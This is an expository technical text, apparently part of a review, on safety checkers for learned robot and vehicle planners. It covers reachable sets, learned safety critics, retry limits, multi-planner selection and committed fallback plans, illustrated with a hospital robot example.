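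In these tests, the checker covered only the next 0.8 seconds. Kochdumper and colleagues acknowledge that their basic method does not guarantee safety beyond its planning horizon. They suggest adding a separate emergency planner or requiring every plan to end in a safe state. The second option would supply the missing condition R_N ⊆ B.

In a test on a small physical racing car, the learned policy crashed into an obstacle on its own but reached the goal with the checker. Finding a safe action took 0.14 seconds on average, and the car kept moving during that time. The paper therefore recommends setting aside a fixed time for the computation and starting the check from all the states the vehicle could be in when that time is up. At full speed, the hospital robot would travel 28 cm in 0.14 seconds, more than a quarter of the metre between the waypoint and the fire door.

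### Predicting distances with a neural network

Reachable sets are harder to compute for a robot arm, because each joint moves all the links beyond it. In *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints*, Michaux, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict the distance between an obstacle and the space an arm might pass through during a movement. They produced about five million training examples with a conventional method that uses polynomial zonotopes. For an arm with seven joints, that method took 1.6 seconds to compute the distance and another 11 seconds to compute how it would change if the plan changed. The network took about 1 millisecond to predict the distance and 6 milliseconds to compute how it would change.

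One experiment compared the neural planner with ARMTD, an earlier planner that computes reachable sets directly. Both plan only movements that end with the arm at rest. With five obstacles and five seconds for each planning step, ARMTD reached the goal in 487 of 500 trials and the neural planner in 401. When the limit was 0.033 seconds, ARMTD never reached the goal, while the neural planner reached it in 384 trials. Neither planner caused a collision.

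The network's predictions were wrong by 0.55 cm on average, but in one test the largest error was 11 cm, and the planner kept only a 3 cm buffer. If an 11 cm error made an obstacle seem farther away than it was, the checker could approve a plan whose reachable set overlapped the obstacle. The arm might still miss the obstacle, because the reachable set usually includes places the arm never visits. There were no collisions in these trials, but Michaux and colleagues write that they would need to bound the network's error before they could guarantee safety.

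### Learned estimates of danger

A checker can also learn to estimate danger without computing a reachable set for each proposal. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) builds on an approach in which a function V is positive for every state from which the system can still avoid failure. The system predicts the next state and follows its usual controller if V is positive there. Otherwise, it switches to a controller trained to keep it safe. An exact V would identify every state from which failure is unavoidable, but a neural network can only approximate it. The paper therefore combines several learned filters with *conformal prediction*, which uses separate test cases to estimate how large a margin is needed to keep errors below a chosen rate. This gives a statistical assurance for cases similar to the test cases, but it cannot rule out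 an error in any particular case.

*Winning a Won Game* (2026) uses such functions for systems that must reach a goal, avoid failure on the way and remain safe after arriving. Its filter doesn't need the system's equations, and it comes with a proof that an acceptable action is always available despite disturbances, as long as the system starts in a certified set of states. But the proof assumes the functions are correct, so errors in learning them could still undermine the guarantee.

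In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a network, the *safety critic*, to recognise dead ends, and a recovery policy solely to avoid violations. The critic scores an action by estimating what would happen if the recovery policy took over immediately afterwards. A violation adds 1 to the score, multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step before it occurs. If the recovery policy can avoid violations, the score should be 0. If the action leads to a dead end from which a violation must follow within H steps, the score is at least γ^H. The checker therefore accepts only actions that score below γ^H.

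Suppose the hospital robot is driving straight at the bed and chooses an action ten times a second. Braking from its top speed takes two seconds, so once a collision is unavoidable, it must happen within 20 steps. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. In the dead end from the earlier example, the robot is moving at 2 m/s and is 1.5 m from the bed, so it will hit the bed after one second even if it brakes. An action leading to this state scores 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is above the threshold, so the checker rejects it.

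An earlier critic scored actions by assuming the task policy would act next, rather than the recovery policy. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that all narrow roads are dangerous, although an expert could take over and steer back. They added each critic to a policy already trained without either on a simulated navigation task. The earlier critic intervened in 55% of steps and the new one in 28%, while violations fell from 11.6% of test episodes to none. In another task, however, violations rose from 0.4% to 3.2%.

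In testing across five tasks, new policies trained together with the critic had violation rates of 1.8% to 9.1%, compared with 4.3% to 90.8% for policies trained without any safety measures. The critic clearly helped, but violation rates stayed well above the zero that the theory guarantees.

The proof assumes that every action always has the same result, that H is known and that the scores are correct. Zhang and colleagues trained the critic on recorded experience, and it may underestimate the danger of situations unlike those in its data. This makes the critic's guarantee weaker than that of a reachable-set checker. If a reachable set is larger than it needs to be, the checker may refuse safe proposals, but it won't accept unsafe ones as long as its assumptions hold. A wrong score from the critic can cause either mistake.

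### Soundness, completeness and safety margins

A checker is *sound* if it makes no false acceptances and *complete* if it makes no false rejections. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Getting close to both within the time available is difficult.

In the fire-door example, the robot passes the waypoint with 1 m left, and its position estimate can be off by 10 cm. A speed of 1.4 m/s is unsafe, while 1.3 and 1.1 m/s are safe. The table shows how the checker's decisions depend on the margin its designers add to the stopping distance.

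| Safety margin | 1.4 m/s (unsafe) | 1.3 m/s (safe) | 1.1 m/s (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | False acceptance | Accepted | Accepted |
| 10 cm | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| 20 cm | Rejected | False rejection | Accepted |
| 50 cm | Rejected | False rejection | False rejection |

A margin of 10 cm makes this checker both sound and complete, because the designers know the largest possible error and the formula for the stopping distance is exact. For most systems with more complicated motion, no one can compute the reachable set exactly. Designers who want soundness have to use a larger set that is certain to contain it, so the checker rejects some safe goals.

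Kochdumper and colleagues list four causes of false rejections in their own method. The checker computes a reachable set that is larger than the true one, and its allowance for approximation errors covers all available actions, even when a particular action needs less. It also enlarges obstacles more than necessary and considers only certain patterns of control over time. They argue that designers can make all four effects as small as they like with finer calculations, but these take longer.

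Slow calculations also cause false rejections, because the system cannot use a plan until the checker has finished checking it. This is probably why ARMTD never reached the goal when it had only 0.033 seconds per step. Michaux and colleagues' network made planning possible at that speed, but it is not provably sound.

Learned critics involve a similar trade-off. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the score above which their critic rejected an action, violations became rarer but the policy earned less reward. False rejections are harder to measure than violations in such experiments. A collision shows that the checker approved something unsafe, but when a robot fails to reach its goal, the checker may have rejected safe proposals or the goal selector may have been poor.

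### When a proposal passes every check but still does harm

A sound checker protects only against dangers that appear in its description of the world. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robotic manipulation, calls the difference between such a description and the real world the *abstraction gap*.

One reason for the gap is that perception can be out of date. Suppose the hospital robot's latest image is half a second old and shows a bed 5 m away. Someone is pushing the bed towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, so the bed is now 75 cm closer than the image shows. A plan to stop 50 cm short of where the bed was would pass the check, but the robot would hit the bed.

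The description may also lack a *predicate*, a property that the checker can test as true or false, such as whether a patch of floor is occupied. Suppose the robot proposes to drive between a patient's bed and a drip stand. The floor is clear and the gap is wide enough, so the checker accepts the goal. But a tube runs from the stand to the patient, and the checker has no predicate for whether two things are connected, so it would make the same mistake even with more accurate measurements of the floor.

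Designers can reduce the first problem by including perception errors in the reachable set. Kochdumper and colleagues start from every state that is consistent with a measurement. For their racing car, they made the error bounds wide enough for the model to cover all the behaviour they had recorded from the real car. A checker can treat moving obstacles in the same way. If nobody pushes a bed faster than 1.5 m/s and the image is half a second old, the checker can extend the bed's outline by 75 cm in every direction, plus the distance the bed could move before the robot stops. Michaux and colleagues suggest treating any hidden part of the scene as an obstacle.

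These measures are convincing when designers know what could be wrong and by how much. But a recording cannot show how the car behaves in conditions it has never driven in, and no margin for position errors will reliably protect the drip tube.

To make up for missing predicates, designers can add rules as they discover new dangers, or add safeguards that work while the robot is moving. A bumper that stops the robot when it feels resistance might limit the harm from snagging the tube, even though the checker has no predicate for tubes. Kim and colleagues support safeguards at several stages, because even a formally verified plan doesn't ensure that a robot's physical contact with the world will be safe.

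Kim and colleagues warn that turning many informal safety rules into strict logical ones can make them contradict each other. For example, a hospital might forbid its robot from stopping within a metre of any door and also require it to stop whenever someone steps in front of it. If someone steps in front of the robot in a corridor lined with doors, the checker might have to reject every proposal.

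## What happens after a proposal is rejected?

The hospital robot keeps moving while it looks for another goal, so its search has to end within two seconds. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance how the robot will choose an alternative, how often it may try, and when it must give up.

### The propose-and-check loop

A system that gives its goal selector more than one chance can work like this:

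1. Propose. The goal selector submits a goal, or a goal with its plan.
2. Check. The safety checker tests the proposal, starting from where the robot will be when the test ends. If the proposal passes, the executor carries it out and the loop ends.
3. Exclude. If the proposal fails, the system adds it to a list of refused goals.
4. Propose again. The selector chooses from the goals that remain.
5. Stop at a limit. The search ends when the system has used up its permitted tries or its time.
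6. Fall back. The robot carries out its fallback.

After a rejection, the system needs to exclude similar unsafe proposals without excluding safe ones. Suppose the checker has rejected a waypoint five metres ahead at 2 m/s. If the system excludes only that exact proposal, the selector may next propose a waypoint 4.9 m ahead, which leaves the robot 1.1 m to stop instead of the 2 m it needs. Excluding the whole corridor would also rule out the original waypoint at 1.4 m/s, which is safe. Knowing why the checker rejected the proposal helps the system decide what to exclude. If the reason is too little stopping room, the system can exclude full-speed proposals for any waypoint with less than 2 m of clear floor beyond it.

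Refusals also go out of date. Someone may move the bed, or the robot may slow down and need less room to stop. The system then has to take some goals off the list of refused goals.

### Five responses to a refusal

Proposing again is only one option. Suppose the selector gives the straight corridor a probability of 0.7, the left corridor 0.2 and the right corridor 0.1, and the checker would accept only the left or right corridor. The table shows what the hospital robot would do under five designs.

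| Response | Result for the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Take the next-ranked goal | Left corridor |
| Draw a new goal | Left or right, perhaps after proposing straight again |
| Mask unsafe goals beforehand | Left or right, without ever proposing straight |
| Replace the goal with a default | Brake |
| Move the goal to the nearest safe one | Same waypoint in the straight corridor, at 1.4 m/s |

Taking the next-ranked goal is simple and predictable. The gem-collecting system of Núñez-Molina and colleagues did this when its planner found no route to the first choice. The method works less well when the top-ranked goals are similar. For example, if the selector ranks individual waypoints instead of corridors, the top ten may all lie just in front of the bed.

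Drawing a new goal after a rejection lets the selector propose lower-ranked goals. Without a list of refused goals, it would still pick the straight corridor seven times out of ten, and finding an acceptable goal would take 3.3 checks on average. With the list, it takes 1.7 on average and never more than two.

*Masking* means removing unsafe goals before the selector chooses. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for actions, and it works in the same way for goals. Let π(g) be the probability that the selector gives to goal g, and let φ(g) be 1 if the goal passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. The masked probability is

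π′(g) = φ(g)π(g) / Σ φ(h)π(h),

where the sum runs over all the goals h. The straight corridor drops to zero, the left corridor rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.3, or about 67%, and the right corridor rises to 33%. Redrawing until a goal passes gives exactly the same probabilities, provided that the checker always gives the same verdict on the same goal and the system can try as often as it likes. Masking therefore leads to the same choices and differs only in the number of checks. It always takes three here, one for each corridor, but the selector then needs only one draw.

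Masking suits a short list of goals, but there is no list to go through when a goal can be any point or speed. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues propose a version that shrinks the selector's whole output range to a range of safe actions. The two ranges must have the same centre, which can rule out many safe actions. The hospital robot's speeds run from 0 to 2 m/s, so the centre is 1 m/s. If speeds up to 1.4 m/s are safe, the largest safe range with that centre is 0.6 to 1.4 m/s, and the robot can no longer choose to stand still.

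*Replacement* substitutes a safe action for the rejected one, even if the two are unrelated. The safe action may be chosen at random from those that passed the check, or it may come from a failsafe controller. Krasowski and colleagues note that the failsafe controller is the only practical option when there is no time to work out which actions are safe.

*Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses a default of this kind on a simulated three-lane highway. Its network chooses between staying in lane, moving left and moving right. Before a lane change, the system predicts the paths of the car and the traffic in the new lane, assuming other drivers keep their speed and lane. If the car would come too close to another, the system cancels the change and the car stays in its lane. The system doesn't have to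 search for another option, but the paper describes no similar test of staying in lane, where a rule-based controller sets the speed. If the hospital robot braked by default, it would stop at the first refusal even though the left corridor was free.

*Projection* replaces the rejected action with the nearest one that passes. Kochdumper and colleagues' checker did this when it changed a setting of 0.6 to just under 0.2. The result depends on how the designers measure distance, and for some choices no sensible measure exists, such as whether the left or the right corridor is "nearer" to the straight one. Projection may also preserve the selector's mistake. For example, slowing to 1.4 m/s makes the original waypoint safe, but the robot then drives up to the bed and has to stop there.

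Staying close to the original proposal can also be an advantage. In *Trajectory Planning Using Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Overtaking Maneuvers in Autonomous Racing* (Ögretmen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a simulated racing car learned to overtake an opponent that moves across the track to block it. The car swerves to one side, draws the opponent over, and passes on the other side. Braking by default would abandon this manoeuvre, but a small correction might save it.

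Their network chooses where the car should be after 2.5 seconds and how it should be moving. If the resulting trajectory would leave the track, turn too tightly or demand too much acceleration, a safety layer generates 800 alternatives by combining 20 sideways positions with 40 speeds. It discards those that break the same limits and picks the one that stays closest to the original throughout. When the researchers added noise to the car's estimate of its opponent's speed, about 15% of runs ended with an infeasible trajectory without the safety layer, and none did with it. The remaining failures were collisions with the opponent. The layer does not check for these because the researchers wanted to avoid predicting the opponent's movements.

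Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone. All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Both tasks involved keeping something steady, so the result provides little evidence about choosing between corridors, where the wrong substitute can send a robot far off course.

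### Excluding goals one at a time

Some goals fail only when the executor tries to plan a route to them. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Learning-Enhanced MPC for Safe Crowd Navigation with Heterogeneous Constraints*, handle this with a mask that excludes more points after each failure. Their robot drives along a corridor among pedestrians and fixed obstacles. A neural network gives each of 81 points around the robot a score z, and the system chooses a point with probability proportional to e^z. To exclude a point, the system replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −10⁸, which makes its probability practically zero and raises the other points' probabilities in proportion.

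The system can rule out a point inside a wall without planning a route to it, but it has to attempt a plan for a point on clear floor. It first searches for a path that avoids where it expects pedestrians to be at each moment. If it finds one, a model predictive controller tries to turn the path into 2.5 seconds of motion that the robot can perform. If either stage fails, the system masks the point and draws another. After a set number of failures, which the paper does not give, the robot brakes. The system clears the list of failed points at every planning step.

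In OASIS, the system built by Hajizadeh and colleagues, the selector receives no signal of a solver failure until the robot has begun to act on the subgoal. Liu and colleagues' system detects the failure before the robot commits to the subgoal, but it has to run another path search, and often another optimisation, each time it draws a new subgoal.

In 500 simulated test trips, Liu and colleagues' robot reached its destination 99.4% of the time on average and collided 0.5% of the time. The success rate rose from 93.8% with 25 candidate points to 95.8% with 49, and stopped improving beyond 81. The paper gives no success rate for a version without the mask because training worked only with the mask, so it is unclear how much the mask helps once the selector has learned which points to avoid.

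The mask also records only whether the executor could find a plan. The controller keeps the robot clear of pedestrians' predicted positions but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, it ignores uncertainty in those predictions. In tests with a physical robot and three pedestrians told not to make way for it, success fell to 84% and collisions rose to 16%, though the stated number of runs, 20, cannot produce either percentage. An earlier system from the same group succeeded 72% of the time, down from 98% in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect errors in perception. A separate safety checker could add the points it rejects as dangerous to the same mask, alongside those the executor cannot reach.

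### Why the number of tries needs a limit

Each further try after a rejection is another chance for the checker to accept an unsafe proposal, unless the checker is sound. Krasowski and colleagues assume a sound checker, so in their case further tries would only take more time.

Let q be the share of proposals that are unsafe, α the false-rejection rate and β the false-acceptance rate. The checker accepts a single proposal with probability

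a = (1 − q)(1 − α) + qβ.

The first term covers the safe proposals that the checker accepts, and the second covers the unsafe ones it accepts. An accepted proposal is therefore unsafe with probability qβ/a.

A checker might refuse 10% of safe proposals and accept 2% of unsafe ones. If half the proposals are unsafe, the acceptance rate a is 0.45 + 0.01 = 0.46, and about 2% of accepted goals are unsafe. If 99% of proposals are unsafe, a is 0.009 + 0.0198 = 0.0288, and about 69% of accepted goals are unsafe. The checker's error rates are the same in both cases, but the share of accepted goals that are unsafe rises because far fewer of the proposals are safe.

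With up to n independent tries, the probability that the robot ends up with an unsafe goal is

(qβ/a) · [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ].

The part in square brackets is the probability that the checker accepts at least one proposal. The table compares limits of five and fifty tries for the same checker.

| Unsafe share of proposals | Safe goal within 5 tries | Unsafe goal within 5 tries | Safe goal within 50 tries | Unsafe goal within 50 tries |
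|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| 90% | 36% | 7% | 83% | 17% |
| 99% | 4% | 9% | 24% | 53% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 64% |

In the remaining cases, the checker accepts nothing and the robot falls back. When half the proposals are unsafe, five tries are nearly as good as fifty. When 90% are unsafe, raising the limit on tries lets the robot find many more safe goals, but the checker also accepts more unsafe ones. When no safe goal exists, more tries can only raise the chance that the checker accepts an unsafe one, and after fifty tries that chance is above half.

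The robot doesn't know which row of the table describes its situation, but repeated rejections are evidence about which one does. Suppose that in 95% of situations half the proposals are unsafe, and that in the other 5% there is no safe goal. If the checker accepts the first proposal, the probability that it is unsafe is 2.4%. After five rejections, the probability that no safe goal exists is 51%, and a goal accepted on the next try is unsafe with probability 6.4%. After ten rejections, these probabilities are 95% and 48%. A goal that passes on the eleventh try therefore deserves far less trust than one that passes on the first, though both passed the same test. In this example, it would be sensible to stop after about five tries.

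A time limit alone may not be strict enough. If the hospital robot needs a tenth of a second to propose and check a goal, it can make 20 attempts in its two seconds. If no safe goal were available, it would have a 33% chance of accepting an unsafe one. A computer twice as fast would allow 40 attempts and raise that chance to 55%. Faster hardware would therefore make the robot more dangerous unless its designers also limited the number of attempts.

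The limit must also apply to the whole situation. If the count resets at each planning step, a robot allowed five attempts per step can make fifty attempts in ten steps. The probability of accepting an unsafe goal after fifty attempts is again 64%. A robot that has already stopped can run into the same problem if it keeps proposing goals until one passes.

### When tries are not independent

These formulas assume that the tries are independent. In practice, a checker's mistakes often have a common cause. If the lidar cannot detect the low frame of the bed, the checker will wrongly accept every waypoint that it could reject only by detecting the frame. If the 2% false-acceptance rate comes entirely from situations like this, fifty tries are no riskier than one, because the checker is wrong every time in 2% of situations and never in the rest. For the same reason, rechecking an accepted goal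 gives no extra protection.

Proposals also tend to resemble each other, so after one waypoint near the bed fails, the next is more likely than usual to fail too. Five tries may therefore be little better than one or two, and the robot more often reaches its limit without finding a safe goal, even when one exists.

Excluding refused goals also means that successive tries are no longer independent, and it reduces the chance of accepting an unsafe goal. Suppose that 80 of 81 points are unsafe and the selector picks among them at random, with the same error rates as before and no limit on tries. If the selector can pick refused points again, the chance of ending up with an unsafe goal is 64%. Excluding them lowers that chance to 53%. The improvement is modest because the checker still has to judge an average of about forty unsafe points before it reaches the safe one.

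Dependence can also raise the false-acceptance rate. A selector that searches for whatever the checker will accept may find unsafe proposals that the checker misses, much as the search studied by Caselli and colleagues exploited errors in a world model. The rate then rises as the search continues, so a figure of 2% measured on ordinary proposals would be too low.

Under most of these complications, the probability of accepting an unsafe goal over n tries is still at most nβ, however the mistakes are related, as long as the average false-acceptance rate on each try is no higher than β. With β = 0.02, the risk is at most 10% for five tries, but for fifty tries the bound is 100% and therefore uninformative. To guarantee a risk below 1% over five tries with this bound, the designers need a false-acceptance rate below 0.2%.

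### Two driving planners and one checker

A system can turn to a second planner instead of asking the same selector again. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner et al., 2026) tests this idea on a simulated car. It combines FlowDrive*, which generates trajectories with a neural network and then applies some rules, with PDM-Closed, which is entirely rule-based. PDM-Closed considers three paths, the centre of the lane and a line one metre to either side, at five speeds each, and picks the best of the 15 options.

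At each time step, both planners submit a trajectory to the same checker. The checker assumes that other road users keep their current velocity and rejects any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. If both trajectories pass, the system chooses the one with the higher score. If only one passes, the system uses that one. If both fail, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², an emergency stop that the checker does not examine.

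The score has the form

S = (collision × road × direction) × progress × performance,

with every factor between 0 and 1. The factors in brackets measure how far the car would overlap another object, whether it would stay on the road, and whether it would drive against the traffic. The progress factor penalises standing still. Performance is a weighted average of the time to a possible collision (weight 7), progress along the route (5) and comfort (2). A trajectory that scores zero on any factor gets zero overall, but the collision factor is lenient towards small overlaps. A trajectory in which 5% of the car's area would overlap another car still scores 0.95 on that factor. The separate check is therefore necessary, because a score alone could favour a quick trajectory that scrapes another vehicle.

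Both planners originally had a similar check of their own, but it worked only below 5 m/s and braked at 4.05 m/s². Le Large and colleagues replaced these checks with the shared one, which works at every speed. They tested several versions on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. In these scenarios, the surrounding vehicles respond to the car. The driving score runs from 0 to 100, and a serious safety violation reduces a scenario's score to zero.

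| Version | Driving score | At-fault collisions | Scenarios scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, own check | 92.18 | 25 | 35 |
| FlowDrive*, own check | 92.96 | 25 | 32 |
| Both planners, no check | 92.82 | 40 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed, shared check | 92.37 | 17 | 28 |
| FlowDrive*, shared check | 93.37 | 15 | 23 |
| Both planners, shared check | 94.18 | 16 | 17 |

Removing the checker from the full system raised collisions from 16 to 40. Le Large and colleagues attribute this difference to verification alone, but the stronger brake must also have contributed. A car travelling at v m/s has 2v metres to stop for a stationary obstacle detected two seconds ahead. Ignoring delays, braking at 8 m/s² is enough at speeds up to 32 m/s (115 km/h), while braking at 4.05 m/s² is enough only up to 16.2 m/s (58 km/h). Le Large and colleagues did not test the new check with the old brake, so their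 results cannot separate the two effects. For the same reason, the fall from 25 collisions to 15 or 17 for the individual planners reflects the combined benefit of the check and the brake.

Adding a second planner did not reduce collisions. The three versions that used the shared check had 15, 16 and 17 collisions, too close to tell them apart. Choosing between two planners did raise the driving score, and it cut the number of scenarios scoring zero to 17, from 23 for the better single planner. Since collisions hardly changed, most of this improvement probably came from avoiding other failures, such as leaving the road.

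The full system, which chooses between two planners, beat both planners used alone in eight of the 14 scenario types, matched the better one in two, and did worse than the better one in four, by up to 2.4 points. In those four, one planner was consistently stronger and the system sometimes switched to the weaker one. The two planners' trajectories scored equally in 52.6% of steps, and the system then used FlowDrive* by default. PDM-Closed scored better in 28.8% of steps and FlowDrive* in 18.6%.

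The advantage was greater in interPlan, a set of 80 less common scenarios. The full system scored 54.10, compared with 44.05 for FlowDrive* and 42.68 for PDM-Closed. In the ten scenarios with crashed cars in the road, each planner scored zero alone, but together they averaged 29.80. Switching between them at each step evidently let the car complete manoeuvres that neither could manage alone, although ten scenarios are too few to say how often this would happen.

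### How often both planners failed

In the nuPlan tests, the checker rejected PDM-Closed's trajectory in 0.45% of time steps and FlowDrive*'s in 0.37%. It rejected at least one of the two in 0.70% of steps and both in 0.12% (197 of 166,806). So in about five out of six steps with a rejection, the other planner had an acceptable trajectory and the car did not need to make an emergency stop.

When the checker rejected FlowDrive*'s trajectory, it also rejected PDM-Closed's about a third of the time. If the planners had failed independently, both would have failed in only about three steps, but they failed together about 70 times as often. An engineer who multiplied the two failure rates would therefore greatly underestimate how often the car needs an emergency stop. Both planners face the same traffic, so a car that suddenly crosses their path can make both trajectories unsafe. In an example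 from Le Large and colleagues, another vehicle turns left across the car's path at an intersection. The checker rejects two nearly identical trajectories, and the car brakes and passes behind the other vehicle. Without the checker, it collides. A wrong forecast can also make the checker reject two safe trajectories at once.

Le Large and colleagues examined all 16 collisions that remained in the full system and concluded that the method of choosing between planners had caused none of them. They attributed ten to the benchmark and judged that no planner could have avoided them. In five of these, the car started in a collision or immediately before an unavoidable one, and in the other five, the recorded data contained false or unstable object detections. In two more, the other vehicle was at fault, but the benchmark's rules assigned fault to the car.

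The researchers were judging their own system when they called ten collisions unavoidable, but if they are right, the checker was more effective than the totals suggest, because those ten presumably also occurred when they removed it. If we exclude them from both totals, the checker reduced collisions from 30 to 6.

The last four collisions resulted from perception noise and from the assumption that other road users keep their current velocity. Every version with the shared checker had these weaknesses. A third planner would probably not have prevented these collisions, because the checker would have tested its trajectories against the same forecast.

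## How can a safe fallback be guaranteed before it is needed?

When both of Mosaic's planners fail, the car brakes, but nothing has checked that braking is safe at that moment. A system can instead check the fallback in advance. Its checker accepts a new plan only if the plan ends in a fallback that also passes the check. The accepted plan becomes the *committed plan*, which the system follows until the checker accepts another. If every later proposal fails, the system finishes the committed plan, including its fallback.

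### How long the robot may drive before braking

Suppose the hospital robot is driving at 2 m/s and its sensors show 5 m of free floor ahead. It needs 2 m to stop, so it can drive 3 m before braking, which takes 1.5 seconds. With d metres of free floor, speed v and deceleration b, the longest permitted drive is

(d − v²/2b) / v seconds.

The checker can accept a plan to drive for 1.5 seconds and then brake for two, but it must reject one that drives for 1.6 seconds before braking, because the robot would stop at 5.2 m, beyond the floor it has seen. If the robot's position estimate could be wrong by 10 cm, the limit on driving time would fall to 1.45 seconds.

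The table shows what happens if the robot checks a new proposal every half second and finds nothing acceptable after the first two.

| Time | Position | Result of the check | Committed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Accepted | Drive until 1.5 s, stop at 5 m |
| 0.5 s | 1 m | Accepted, with free floor now visible to 6 m | Drive until 2 s, stop at 6 m |
| 1 s | 2 m | Rejected | Unchanged |
| 1.5 s | 3 m | Rejected | Unchanged |
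| 2 s | 4 m | Rejected | Unchanged, braking begins |
| 4 s | 6 m | Rejected at every check since | Unchanged, robot at rest |

The first rejection has no visible effect, because the robot still has a second of approved driving left. The robot can also recover while braking. If the checker accepts a left turn at 2.5 seconds, when the robot has slowed to 1.5 m/s, the robot takes the turn without stopping.

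This arrangement limits the robot's speed. To drive steadily down an empty corridor, the robot must be able to continue until the next check and then stop within the floor it can see. With 5 m of visible floor, a check every half second and braking at 1 m/s², that means 0.5v + v²/2 ≤ 5, or a speed of at most 2.7 m/s. At a higher speed, it would have to start braking before the next check could extend its plan.

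### How gatekeeper builds a committed plan

A method called gatekeeper, which sits between the planner and the low-level controller, applies this idea to machines in general. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) sets out its theory, starting from a backup set. For the hospital robot, this again means standing still.

The planner supplies a *nominal plan* for the next T_H seconds, which may be unsafe, and gatekeeper builds *candidate plans* from it. Each candidate follows the nominal plan until a *switch time* t_s, then follows a backup manoeuvre that reaches the backup set within T_B seconds. After that, the backup controller takes over permanently. A candidate is valid if the system stays in the safe set from now until t_s + T_B. In the robot's first plan, t_s is 1.5 seconds and T_B is 2 seconds, so the check covers 3.5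 seconds.

At each planning step, gatekeeper tries a range of switch times and commits to the best valid candidate. If none is valid, it keeps the plan it has already committed to. The checker can therefore accept part of a proposal. Driving down the corridor for ten seconds would be unsafe, but the robot can still carry out the first 1.5 seconds.

### Why a short check gives lasting safety

The check covers only 3.5 seconds, yet it shows that the robot will be safe for all later time. The proof has four steps:

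1. The plan is safe at every moment up to t_s + T_B, because the checker has tested that whole period.
2. At t_s + T_B the system is in the backup set, because every backup manoeuvre ends there.
3. From then on, the backup controller keeps the system in the backup set.
4. The backup set lies entirely within the safe set, so the system remains safe.

This proves that a single plan is safe. To extend the proof to a whole trip, suppose the robot has a valid committed plan at one planning step. At the next step, it either commits to a new valid plan or keeps the old one, whose remaining part is still valid because the plan was safe for all later time. So if the robot starts the trip with a valid plan, it always has one.

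As with Simplex, none of this depends on the goal selector. If the selector crashed and never recovered, the robot would finish its committed plan, stop and stay there.

### What the fallback costs in performance

Agrawal and Panagou also limit how much performance the method can lose. Let L(t) measure how far the committed plan departs from the nominal plan at time t, with L(t) = 0 when the two are identical. They are identical until the switch time, so only the time after it counts. If the planning step begins at t_k, then

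loss ≤ ∫ L(t) dt, from t_s to t_k + T_H.

The loss is the committed plan's cost minus the cost of the best plan that is safe and ends in the backup set. The best plan's cost cannot be below zero, so the loss is at most the committed plan's cost. The system can calculate this limit while it runs, without finding the best plan.

For example, let L(t) be 1 whenever the two plans differ, so that the cost is the number of seconds spent off the nominal plan. If the hospital robot's nominal plan is to drive straight for three seconds and the robot switches to braking after 1.5, the bound is 1.5 seconds. The bound can be pessimistic. Here the robot has lost nothing relative to other safe plans, because they must all spend at least 1.5 seconds off the nominal plan for the robot to stop within the free floor. The bound also covers only one planning step and takes the nominal plan as its standard, so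 a small bound doesn't mean that the robot is making progress.

If the backup manoeuvre is the best available, choosing the best switch time gives the best overall plan. The system then searches over only that one number instead of optimising the whole trajectory.

Agrawal and Panagou tested this on a simulated formation of three aircraft that had to avoid 24 zones within reach of enemy weapons. The aircraft had to keep their speed between 0.8 and 1.0 units, so they could not stop. The leader followed a safe path computed in advance, and the two followers tried to hold fixed positions beside the leader. The backup set was the leader's path, so a follower that could not safely hold its position joined that path until it could return.

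Only gatekeeper kept all the aircraft out of the zones. Some aircraft entered them under a controller using barrier constraints, similar to the one in OASIS, and under a full trajectory optimiser. Computing the flights took 3.6 seconds with gatekeeper, 9.5 with the barrier controller and 303 with the optimiser. Gatekeeper's followers stayed about as close to their positions as the optimiser's. The 3.6 seconds exclude about 13 seconds spent computing the leader's path, which supplied the hardest part of the fallback. The test also did not account for collisions between the aircraft.

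### Why it helps to try several switch times

An older method, *model predictive shielding*, tries only one switch time. It checks whether the system could follow the proposal for a single control step and then switch to the backup. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) prove in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that this method is a special case of gatekeeper. When both methods make a fresh check with the same backup, gatekeeper accepts every proposal that shielding would, and sometimes others.

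Suppose the hospital robot is driving at 2 m/s towards a doorway in which it must not stop. The doorway extends from 1.5 m to 3 m ahead, and the floor beyond it is free up to 5 m. If the robot drives for another tenth of a second and then brakes, it will stop after 2.2 m, in the doorway, so shielding rejects the proposal. If it drives for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds before braking, it will stop safely on the far side. Gatekeeper can find such a plan by searching over switch times. Once the robot has committed to the plan, braking early would no longer be safe, so its fallback is to finish the plan, including the drive through the doorway.

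Kim and colleagues compared the methods in a simulated hallway with a safe pocket at one side. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup was to drive to the pocket and wait. With shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. It also failed to reach the goal with a barrier method built on the same backup. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once, then left the pocket and reached the goal. It followed its normal controller 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% under shielding and 28.8% under the barrier method.

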